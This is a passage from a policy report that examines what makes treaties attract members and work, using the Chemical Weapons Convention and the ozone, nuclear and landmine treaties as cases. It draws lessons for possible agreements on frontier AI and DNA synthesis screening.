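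But *Before Ratification* offers another explanation. A state that wants a treaty to enter into force may change its policies early to persuade other states to ratify. A researcher who compares policies before and after entry into force would then find no change, because the new policy was already in place. In that case the prospect of a binding treaty caused the early action, and a declaration might not have the same effect.

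Evidence that a policy works does not show that governments need a treaty to adopt it. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* makes this distinction for smoking, where many national measures have proved effective but governments might have adopted them without a treaty. Likewise, a trial in which screening stops dangerous DNA orders would support a screening law in each country, but it would not show that governments need a treaty to pass one.

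### Which terms attract members

The other prediction, that demanding terms deter states from joining, is easier to test because ratifications are public. Bernauer and colleagues counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006, allowing for how long each had been open for ratification. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. The team also read each treaty and recorded whether it contained certain features. The table shows the difference in ratifications associated with each feature, other things being equal. The 95 percent intervals are calculated from the paper's coefficients and standard errors.

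| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, quantified obligations | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | −56% to −3% |

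Bernauer and his co-authors conclude that negotiators don't necessarily need to water down a treaty to win members. Specific obligations did deter states from joining, though an earlier working paper had found that effect insignificant. Monitoring and enforcement did not measurably deter them, but the intervals are wide, and the data are compatible with either one reducing ratifications by about a fifth.

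The figure for assistance to developing countries is too large to take as the effect of money alone. As the paper acknowledges, treaties that need both rich and poor countries are the most likely to offer assistance. Diplomats writing a treaty for the whole world will probably include a fund, and will also work hard to recruit every country. The direction of the result is still believable, particularly since assistance mattered more among the poorest countries.

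Later work has challenged the reassuring result on monitoring and enforcement. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, report that Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi found in 2016 that strong obligations, monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement all made ratification less likely. Spilker and Koubi had both worked on the 2013 study, and both studies found that assistance attracts members. Koubi and colleagues followed 154 countries' decisions on 178 treaties from 1950 to 2011, and found that states were more likely to ratify treaties that admit non-governmental organisations to members' meetings. They count companies and business associations among these organisations, so the finding could matter for AI and DNA synthesis, where firms hold much of the expertise.

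### The treaties that nobody concluded

A database of treaties leaves out negotiations that failed. Suppose diplomats open twenty negotiations, ten with tough inspections and ten without. Eight of the ten with inspections collapse because important states refuse them. The other two, and all ten without inspections, produce treaties with 150 members each. A researcher who counts ratifications would find that inspections did not reduce membership, although they had caused eight negotiations to fail.

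Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this gap, accepting that governments may keep the toughest problems off the agenda. They also accept that the conflict between depth and participation may appear during bargaining, before any state can ratify. But they reply that if bargaining had removed everything governments disliked, treaties would not differ so much in how many ratifications they attract. This is a fair answer to the claim that bargaining explains everything, but it doesn't show how many demanding treaties failed. Their results are therefore more useful to diplomats who already have an agreed text than to those deciding whether to propose inspections of data centres.

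### What carries over to arms and dual-use technology

Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement improves treaties' results, and Bernauer and colleagues found that it does not reduce membership. Together, these findings do not establish that every treaty should include enforcement, because the two studies define it differently. Hoffman's team meant penalties such as fines and expulsion. Bernauer's team counted any enforcement provision, citing as an example the Kyoto Protocol's use of a standing body to oversee implementation. They acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that most such provisions are "little more than nominal." States may willingly join a treaty overseen by a committee with little power and still refuse one that could cut off their trade. Assistance encourages states to join, but it was not among the four mechanisms that Hoffman's team compared, so the review does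 not show whether those states then behave differently.

Neither study provides much evidence on whether penalties would work in an arms treaty, because Bernauer's sample contains only environmental treaties and none of the security treaties in Hoffman's had an enforcement mechanism. The finding that oversight and transparency achieve little may not apply to arms treaties either. A human rights monitor usually reports on how a government treats its own people, and other governments can ignore the report with little risk to themselves. An arms inspector reports to rival governments whose safety depends on compliance and who may rearm if the inspector reports a violation.

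These studies are also limited by how they count states. A tally of ratifications gives a state with no AI industry the same weight as the United States. Bernauer's team repeated its analysis for groups such as the richest tenth of countries and got similar results, but even that tenth has more members than a small producer agreement would, and such an agreement might depend on two or three countries. An average over many countries is little help in predicting what one government will do.

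Success is also harder to measure when a treaty aims to prevent a rare disaster. Trade rises or falls every year, but decades might pass without an engineered pandemic whether or not a treaty was working. Researchers would have to study intermediate results, such as the share of DNA orders that providers screen. They could use those figures to check whether states had kept their promises, but not to measure how much the risk had fallen.

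The findings on membership probably apply best to DNA synthesis, where many countries could sensibly take part and some would need help with software and trained staff. Assistance is unlikely to sway the states that build frontier AI, since they can already pay for their own safety measures. For them, the closest precedent in these studies is the trade treaty, whose members keep their promises because they want what the other members provide.

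## How the Chemical Weapons Convention reached 193 States Parties

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent for a near-universal treaty on AI or synthetic biology, because it has inspectors and penalties and almost every state belongs to it. Averages over dozens of treaties don't show why particular governments joined this one, but the date on which each state joined is public, so anyone can check some of the usual explanations for its success.

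### Members and holdouts

The UN also has 193 members, but the two lists differ. The Convention's parties are 189 UN members plus the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See and Palestine. Four UN members have stayed out, which brings the number of eligible states to 197. According to *Becoming the largest weapon-control treaty*, a 2015 article in The Trench by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, any state can join and existing members do not vote on newcomers. Taiwan is not among the 197 because the UN, which keeps the treaty's documents, does not treat it as a state.

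No state has joined the Convention since Palestine in 2018. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the Convention. Its *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) listed Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan as the only states that had not joined by August 2025. The Convention still had 193 States Parties when their annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

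Israel signed the Convention on 13 January 1993, the first day it could, but has not ratified it. In The Forward's *Israel Won't Ratify Chemical Arms Treaty Before Its Neighbors Do, Officials Say*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Yigal Palmor blamed other states in the region. He said that some of them had used chemical weapons and had indicated that they would stay outside the Convention even if Israel ratified it, and that some called for Israel's destruction. Syria has since joined, which weakens his argument, but Egypt has not.

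Egypt's objection concerns nuclear weapons. In 1981, Egypt ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop those weapons from spreading. Ahram Online's *Egypt renews call for ME free of nuclear weapons* describes Egypt's long campaign to make Israel join too. Israel once told a UN committee that it was surprised to hear this from a state outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to a transcript in Human Rights Voices' *First Committee on Disarmament*, Egypt's delegate replied by repeating the invitation to Israel. Egypt may see its own membership as something to trade for Israel's. Zanders argues that neither country would lose any security by joining.

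A hostile neighbour outside the treaty is a reason to hesitate, but other states have joined without waiting for their enemies. Iran, which Iraq attacked with chemical weapons in the 1980s, ratified in 1997, more than eleven years before Iraq acceded. South Korea ratified the same year, although North Korea has never signed.

North Korea has given the OPCW no reason for not joining, and it did not formally respond to any of the organisation's approaches in the year to August 2025. South Sudan has stated no objection. In December 2017, one of its senior officials told the annual conference that the country had "no reason to sit on the fence," as The Independent (Uganda)'s *S. Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention* reported. Eye Radio's *South Sudan to join Chemical Weapons Convention* added that the accession bill was waiting to go to parliament. Nearly nine years later, the country has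 not joined. It became independent only in 2011 and was in civil war from 2013, and Zanders noted that its expected membership date slipped as peace efforts faltered.

### How membership grew

Negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, worked on the text from 1980 until September 1992. At a ceremony in Paris in January 1993, 130 states signed it in three days. These figures and the ones below are counts of entries in OPCW's *Status of Participation in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018), which lists the date each state submitted its ratification or accession documents.

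The Convention was due to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the sixty-fifth on 31 October 1996, before the United States, Russia or China had ratified. Another 22 states ratified during the 180 days, 12 of them in the last four days. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April 1997. The Convention therefore entered into force on 29 April with 87 States Parties. Cuba deposited its ratification that same day and became a party a month later.

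| Date | What had happened | States that had joined |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary's ratification started the countdown | 65 |
| 29 April 1997 | The Convention entered into force | 87 |
| End of 1997 | Pakistan, Iran and Russia had ratified | 106 |
| End of 2000 | Members had stopped some chemical trade with outsiders | 141 |
| End of 2005 | The OPCW had campaigned for new members for two years | 175 |
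| End of 2009 | Iraq had joined | 188 |
| September 2013 | Syria joined, after Somalia in May | 190 |
| September 2015 | Angola joined, after Myanmar in July | 192 |
| May 2018 | Palestine joined | 193 |

The rush of ratifications in April 1997 suggests that governments were responding to the deadline. A state that missed it would have had no vote at the first conference that May, where members began setting up the inspectorate. The deadline could have this effect only because no single state could delay it. If the treaty had required Russia's ratification, it could not have entered into force until Russia ratified in November.

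Membership took 21 years to grow from 87 states to 193, and the last accession came 38 years after the talks opened. On the same timetable, an AI treaty with similar ambitions would not reach near-universal membership until the 2060s, even if governments agreed tomorrow to negotiate one. Some treaties have moved faster, but the chemical weapons case gives no reason to expect a treaty with inspections to cover the world within a few years.

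### What drew states in

The usual explanation begins with the two superpowers. In June 1990, before the Convention's text was finished, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and to cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons. The agreement never entered into force, but it mattered because of the size of the two stockpiles. Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tons of the most dangerous category of chemical weapons and the United States 27,771, according to the Arms Control Association. The two stockpiles made up about 96 percent of the world's declared total, and no other state declared as much as 2 percent.

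The core of this near-universal treaty was therefore an understanding between two states that held nearly all the weapons it banned. That the understanding came first fits the view that such agreements make a wider treaty possible. It is weaker evidence about why the other members joined. Fiji was the first state to ratify, a week after it signed, and a deal between superpowers is not an obvious reason for it to have done so.

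Industry support is another possible reason so many states joined the Convention. The main American chemical trade association took part in the talks and then campaigned for ratification, even though the treaty allows inspections of private chemical plants. It did so partly because its members feared losing exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty with 74 votes, only seven more than required, so determined opposition from the industry could have kept the United States out. Manufacturers' support therefore probably mattered a great deal in the United States and other countries with large chemical industries.

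It cannot explain most of the membership, because most members have little for inspectors to visit. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counts 80 States Parties with at least one chemical plant that they must declare. For the other 113, joining mainly means doing some paperwork, passing a law and paying a yearly contribution. The OPCW's budget for 2024 was about €80 million, and members fund it according to national income (WFUNA, *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide*, 2026).

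The limits on trade with outsiders resemble the penalty in Barrett's tipping-point model, since each new member is one more supplier that a non-member cannot use. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 contains those it makes in bulk. Members may not transfer Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to non-members, and may export Schedule 3 chemicals to them only with a certificate stating the intended use.

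The ban on Schedule 2 trade with states outside the convention began on 29 April 2000. Joining dates provide a rough test of its effect, because if the ban drew states in, some should have joined shortly before it began. Six states joined in the first four months of 2000, including Colombia, Kazakhstan and Malaysia, compared with eight in the whole of 1999 and four in the whole of 2001. But another six joined in 2000 after the ban had begun. The ban may have persuaded a few states with industries to protect, and others could have joined earlier because they saw it coming, but there is no sign in the dates that it persuaded dozens.

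The penalty is also mild. For 2023, members reported trade in about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals, so the Schedule 2 ban covers less than 2 percent of the tonnage, though possibly more of the value. Seven members reported Schedule 3 exports to three of the four non-members. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have been under these limits for more than 25 years without joining. A ban on selling advanced chips to non-members would be a much harsher penalty, so the weak effect of the chemical limits does not show that such a ban would fail.

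Members also receive help from the OPCW, which trains customs officers, chemists and emergency crews, advises governments on the laws they must pass, and coordinates aid to a member that suffers or fears a chemical attack. In 2024 it ran 97 training activities and programmes for 2,765 experts. This fits Bernauer and colleagues' finding that treaties offering assistance attract more ratifications, especially from poor countries. Yet South Sudan, which could expect more help than most, has still not completed the process of joining.

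The timing also leaves the effect of the recruitment campaign unclear. The OPCW's governing council adopted an action plan for universal membership in October 2003. Seven states joined over 2001 and 2002, and 17 joined over 2004 and 2005. But nine had already joined in 2003 before the plan, so the campaign may have sustained an increase that was under way for other reasons.

The remaining explanation is that most governments did not want chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can keep fighting through a gas attack, and wind can carry the gas back towards the side that released it. States had also agreed in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 not to use chemical weapons in war. Trust & Verify (2025), a newsletter on treaty monitoring, counts 147 parties to that agreement. The Convention's records support this explanation, since only 8 members ever declared a stockpile and only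 14 declared a factory that had made the weapons.

The Convention's own incentives were not enough to bring in some states that saw a use for chemical weapons. Three of the eight states that declared stockpiles joined under pressure or after a war. Libya acceded in January 2004, weeks after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its weapons programmes. Iraq joined in 2009, six years after an American-led invasion, and Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes.

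Of these causes, the low value of chemical weapons to most states applies most widely, to nearly every member. The superpower deal and industry support mattered most for agreeing on a text and bringing in the states with the largest stockpiles. Trade limits and assistance may have led some states to join sooner. The causes are hard to separate because they operated together in a single case.

### Declarations and inspections

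Verification starts with governments' own declarations. A new member has 30 days to declare its stockpiles, any weapons factories it has had since 1946, and the plants that make or use listed chemicals. After that it must report every year. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, reports on past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for the coming year are due 60 or 90 days before it begins, depending on the chemical.

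Governments' declarations are often late or inaccurate. In 2024, 76 of the 102 states that reported their past activity did so on time. When the OPCW compared exporters' and importers' declarations, it found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 transfers above the reporting threshold, or about 70 percent. A discrepancy does not imply cheating, but there are so many that a real diversion would be hard to spot.

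The OPCW then sends inspectors to check the declarations. They monitored the destruction of the weapons while stockpiles remained, but now they mostly visit industrial sites. In 2024, the OPCW completed 200 industrial inspections among 5,072 eligible sites. It concentrated on the most dangerous chemicals, visiting 39 percent of Schedule 1 sites but only 3 percent of Schedule 3 sites. It visited 137 of the 4,441 plants that make other organic chemicals, a rate of about one inspection per plant every 32 years.

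The OPCW identified no uncertainties about compliance in the 200 visits, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Inspectors took samples for analysis on only six of the 200. Before the pandemic, the organisation carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, and Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* welcomed a plan to return to that number in 2027. Inspections on this scale can discourage a company or government from using a declared plant to make weapons, but they are much less likely to find a small undeclared workshop.

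The Convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. This is an unusually strong power for an international body, but no member had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024.

Governments probably avoid challenge inspections because the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim innocence. Members have preferred other methods, such as special investigation teams, requests for clarification and visits requested by the host state. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but after more than 25 years without one, a government planning a secret programme has little reason to expect one. Anyone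 designing a treaty on AI data centres or DNA laboratories should therefore be cautious about relying on a power that members must choose to use against each other.

### The destruction of the stockpiles

The treaty's clearest achievement is the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared. These totaled 72,304 tons, according to an OPCW paper published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States destroyed the last weapon, a rocket containing about 4.5 kilograms of sarin, at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. Members also destroyed 74 of the 97 declared weapons factories and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. OPCW inspectors verified the work.

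Destruction of the declared chemical weapons finished well behind schedule. The original deadline was April 2007, and the treaty allowed an extension of at most five years. Albania, India and South Korea finished by 2009, but Russia needed until September 2017 and the United States until July 2023. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls that there was no legal basis for extending the deadline beyond 2012. After "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates," the members let the states with large stockpiles continue if they accepted additional transparency measures. This was sensible, since penalties would not have sped up destruction, but it also shows how little other members could do when the two most important ones missed a binding deadline.

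The United States would probably have destroyed a large part of its stockpile without the Convention. Congress ordered the army in 1985 to destroy most of its older chemical weapons, more than seven years before the Convention opened for signature. This is the selection problem that von Stein raised about currency rules, where states promise what they already intend to do. The Convention added inspectors who could assure each superpower that the other was also destroying its weapons, and an obligation that outlasted several changes of government in Washington and Moscow.

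Disarmament of this kind depended on the weapons being physical objects. Inspectors could count shells, watch workers destroy them and be confident that those particular shells could never be used. A government could delete a dangerous AI model in front of inspectors just as easily, but the inspectors could not tell whether it had kept a copy.

### What membership did not prevent

Syria acceded on 14 September 2013, less than a month after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons, and members arranged their destruction. In April 2017, another sarin attack killed scores of people in the village of Khan Sheikhun. A joint UN and OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Western Powers Seek Condemnation of Syria over Sarin Attacks*, Syria denied using chemical weapons, and both it and Russia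 dismissed the findings of a later OPCW investigation into other attacks.

From 2014, OPCW inspectors raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration of its stockpile, and only 7 had been settled by the end of 2024. Under their questioning, Syria amended the declaration 20 times, admitting among other things to another weapons factory and to work on six more chemical agents. The OPCW told its members year after year that it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete. But its investigators could not enter the relevant places without Syria's consent. A speaker in a 2023 United Nations debate recalled that the members suspended Syria's rights under the treaty only in April 2021, which was four years after the attack on Khan Sheikhun.

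After the government fell and President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, Syria's new authorities opened sites inspectors had never been able to enter. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors found a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, and in August they confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, as the Arabic edition of Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. By October, the members had restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

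The Russian cases involve much smaller quantities. Russia completed the verified destruction of its declared stockpile in September 2017. The British government says that within six months Russian operatives used Novichok, a nerve agent, in an attack in England that led to the death of a bystander, Dawn Sturgess. It also says that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent in 2020, and that Russia "highly likely" killed him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies responsibility. An assassin needs so little of these substances that routine industrial inspections would have almost no chance of finding the source.

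Britain responded to both attacks through its own law. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reported that on 6 July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two research laboratories that it accuses of helping to develop the poisons. Penalties under the Convention would have required other members to agree, and for the gravest cases the Convention relies on the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A treaty can define an offence that national governments then punish, but Britain's sanctions came eight years after the first attack and can do little to people who stay in Russia.

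Britain also accuses Russia of using tear gas and other toxic chemicals against Ukrainian troops. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In 2024, two laboratories working for the OPCW found a tear gas called CS in a grenade and in soil that Ukraine had collected from a trench. The results did not show who had used the gas. In November 2026 Britain asked other members to support an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible.

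The most recent case is Sudan, a member since 1999. The United States determined in May 2025 that the Sudanese government had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Newspaper investigations published in September 2026 reported that the army had developed, tested and stockpiled them during 2024, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). OPCW Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said in November that nobody had given her staff detailed evidence and that they were waiting for Sudan's own investigation. Sudan has lost its seat on the Executive Council. If the allegations are true, a member built a new arsenal in about six months without inspectors noticing.

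These cases are few, and most members have never faced a serious accusation. That is weak evidence that the treaty restrains anyone, because most members never wanted chemical weapons. A better test is how governments behaved when they saw a use for the weapons. Syria kept part of its arsenal and used it in a war it feared losing, while Russia and the United States gave up enormous stockpiles that no longer had much military purpose.

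Even so, the Convention probably made chemical weapons riskier to use. It gave other governments an agreed definition of the offence, laboratories whose results are hard to dismiss, and a public record that prosecutors may one day use. Without it, Syria might have kept all of the stockpile it declared in 2013. Removing those weapons required both the threat of air strikes and the treaty's procedure, since air strikes alone could not have destroyed 1,300 tons of chemicals safely.

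### The conditions behind the number

Membership of 193 rested on a combination of circumstances:

1. **Most members gave up very little.** Of the 193 parties, 185 declared no stockpile and 113 have no plant to declare. This condition has the strongest evidence behind it.
2. **The main possessors wanted to disarm.** Two states held about 96 percent of the declared stockpile and had agreed on deep cuts before the text was finished.
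3. **The largest affected industry supported the treaty.** This mattered most in the few countries where manufacturers could have blocked ratification.
4. **No holdout had a veto.** Any 65 ratifications could bring the Convention into force, so states that wanted to wait could not make the others wait with them.
5. **Staying out had a price and joining had benefits.** Trade limits and assistance worked in the right direction, but the dates of accession suggest that their effect was modest.
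6. **States had condemned the weapons long before.** Governments had promised since 1925 not to use them in war, so the Convention extended a rule that most already accepted.
7. **Powerful states forced some of the hardest cases.** Syria joined under a military threat, and Libya and Iraq joined after pressure or war.
8. **Members had time.** They could wait two decades for the last hundred or so states because most of those states posed little danger in the meantime.

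Inspections did not keep states from joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they don't explain its wide membership, since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and had 189 members in 2025, only four fewer. The convention's membership is good evidence that almost every state will accept inspections when it has little to hide and little to lose. This suggests that a wide treaty on DNA screening is possible if the states with large industries agree first, because it would require little of states without providers. It offers much less support for a treaty limiting frontier AI, because the states that would have to make concessions see the technology as a source of wealth and military power. Their position is closer to that of the superpowers in the 1990 talks, which succeeded after both sides had largely stopped wanting chemical weapons.

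## Four treaties that show when wide membership works, fails or shrinks

Any 65 states could bring the Chemical Weapons Convention into force, and its members placed only mild limits on trade with non-members. Negotiators of the treaties on the ozone layer, nuclear weapons, nuclear tests and landmines made different choices. Those choices affected which states joined, which could delay the others and, for landmines, when some members left.

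### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, describes it in the bulletin *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* as one of the few treaties that every state has ratified.

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators wanted its first members to account for most of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 16* says the protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had joined by then and together accounted for two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Enough joined in time to meet both conditions. One large consumer could not block the protocol by refusing to join unless it accounted for more than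 a third of that consumption.

The first obligations were moderate. The original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, required members to cut production of the main chemicals to half its 1986 level, with some extra allowed for supplying poorer countries. The cut would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority that also represented two-thirds of consumption voted to stop it. A small group therefore could not block it, as one could in the consensus-based world trade system. Members later tightened the limits and in 2016 agreed to add HFCs, refrigerants that warm the climate. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment that each state must ratify separately, which can be slow. In November 2026 Iran blamed American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure for delaying its ratification of the HFC amendment, according to the Tehran Times' *MOP38*.

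The protocol also restricts members' trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. This helped to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, because a factory that moved would lose most of its customers. Later deadlines and, from the early 1990s, money from a dedicated fund helped to bring in poorer countries. An executive committee manages the fund, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects it finances, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes.

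World production of these chemicals fell 98 percent, from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. The protocol did not cause all of that fall because, as Barrett argued, industrial countries would have wanted a ban anyway. It probably contributed most in the poorer countries, where governments had less reason to act alone.

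Even with every country as a member, the Montreal Protocol doesn't limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Its negotiators exempted this use because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of the chemicals escaped. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption no longer holds. Use as raw material grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's summary of the results, *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

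### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives its members unequal duties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons but must pursue negotiations on disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty could enter into force only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states had ratified it. There was little risk that one of the three named states would block it, because they were already sponsoring it. France and China were not named, and they joined only in 1992.

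About 190 states belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first weapon three years later. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and nine nuclear-armed states is a small number after more than 80 years of nuclear weapons. But most members never tried to build a bomb, and some relied on American protection instead. The states that most wanted one stayed out or left. Inspections do more for members that could build a weapon but would rather not if their neighbours also hold back.

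Members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a draft very early and brought the members remarkably close to agreement. The modest draft reaffirmed commitments from earlier conferences (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping words that faulted Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept them and complained that the draft no longer included a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

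Three conferences in a row have now failed, for the first time. The United States blocked agreement in 2015, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Every existing duty remains in force, but members have gone 16 years without agreeing on how to strengthen the treaty, which would be too long a gap for rules on AI. The attacks may also make it harder to persuade countries to accept inspections, since two governments bombed the sites even though Iran had admitted inspectors to them.

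### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. By July 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to a factsheet from CTBTO (2026), the body preparing for the treaty to take effect. It has never taken effect, although almost any other treaty would have done so with fewer ratifications.

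The treaty is not in force because all 44 states that the negotiators listed as having nuclear technology must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. It would enter into force 180 days after the last of them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but never ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Its foreign ministry said that this restored the balance with the United States, according to *"Amenaza directa a la moratoria"* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

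Testing nevertheless almost stopped. Governments carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the five decades before 1996, or about 40 a year. Since then they have tested on 10 occasions, and in this century only North Korea has done so. The CTBTO credits the treaty with creating a "firm and virtually unchallenged" norm. However, the treaty is more likely to have prolonged the restraint than to have started it, because the largest testers had stopped before it existed. The Soviet Union began its moratorium in 1990, and the United States held its last test in 1992. Both had also learned a great deal from hundreds of earlier explosions, so they gave up less by stopping than a new nuclear power would have.

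It may have done so partly by making secret tests harder. The CTBTO has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, although the treaty is not in force. More than 90 percent of its 337 planned monitoring facilities are already operating. They monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. They detected every test that North Korea declared.

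On-site inspections, however, can begin only when the treaty is in force. In October 2025 President Trump ordered preparations for new American tests and accused Russia and China of testing. Both deny it, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia says it will respond if the United States tests. An inspection could help settle such an accusation, but no state can yet request one.

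### The Ottawa landmine treaty

The governments behind the 1997 Ottawa treaty decided to start without the states that were hardest to persuade. The treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, and its ban on making, storing, trading and using antipersonnel mines took effect in March 1999. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined. They are among 35 states outside the treaty, according to *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report published by Boursorama.

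The members have still destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and 157 of the 162 current members report that they have none left, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban, so it has an interest in the ban's success, but it also reports failures. Greece and Ukraine still hold stockpiles they promised to destroy. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members.

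The ban also seems to have influenced at least one non-member, the United States. It argued that it needed mines in Korea, yet for years it made no new ones and used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. The United States had no treaty duty to continue this restraint, and *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes how it weakened. President Biden's administration announced in late 2024 that it would send mines to Ukraine, and in December 2025 the Pentagon lifted geographic limits on American use.

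Five members then became the first to leave, all citing the threat from Russia. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's mines alone would equal more than a quarter of all those that members have destroyed.

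A state cannot complete its withdrawal from the Ottawa treaty while it is at war. If any of the five states had entered an armed conflict within the six months, its withdrawal would not have taken effect (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The rule is meant to keep members bound when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave before one begins.

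Ukraine had waited too long to leave the treaty, because members cannot leave while they are at war. In July 2025 it announced instead that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. The other members rejected the move and invited Ukraine to "further engage", but Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some dropped from drones.

The treaty lost only five of its 166 members, and Lebanon joined in the same period. All five border Russia, which is outside the treaty and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed, so the threat from Russia does not fully explain the departures.

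### Comparing the four

| Treaty | Parties | Main producers or possessors | Inspection | Trade penalty for outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Every state | Inside | Members report their own figures | Yes | Production down 98 percent from 1986 to 2016 |
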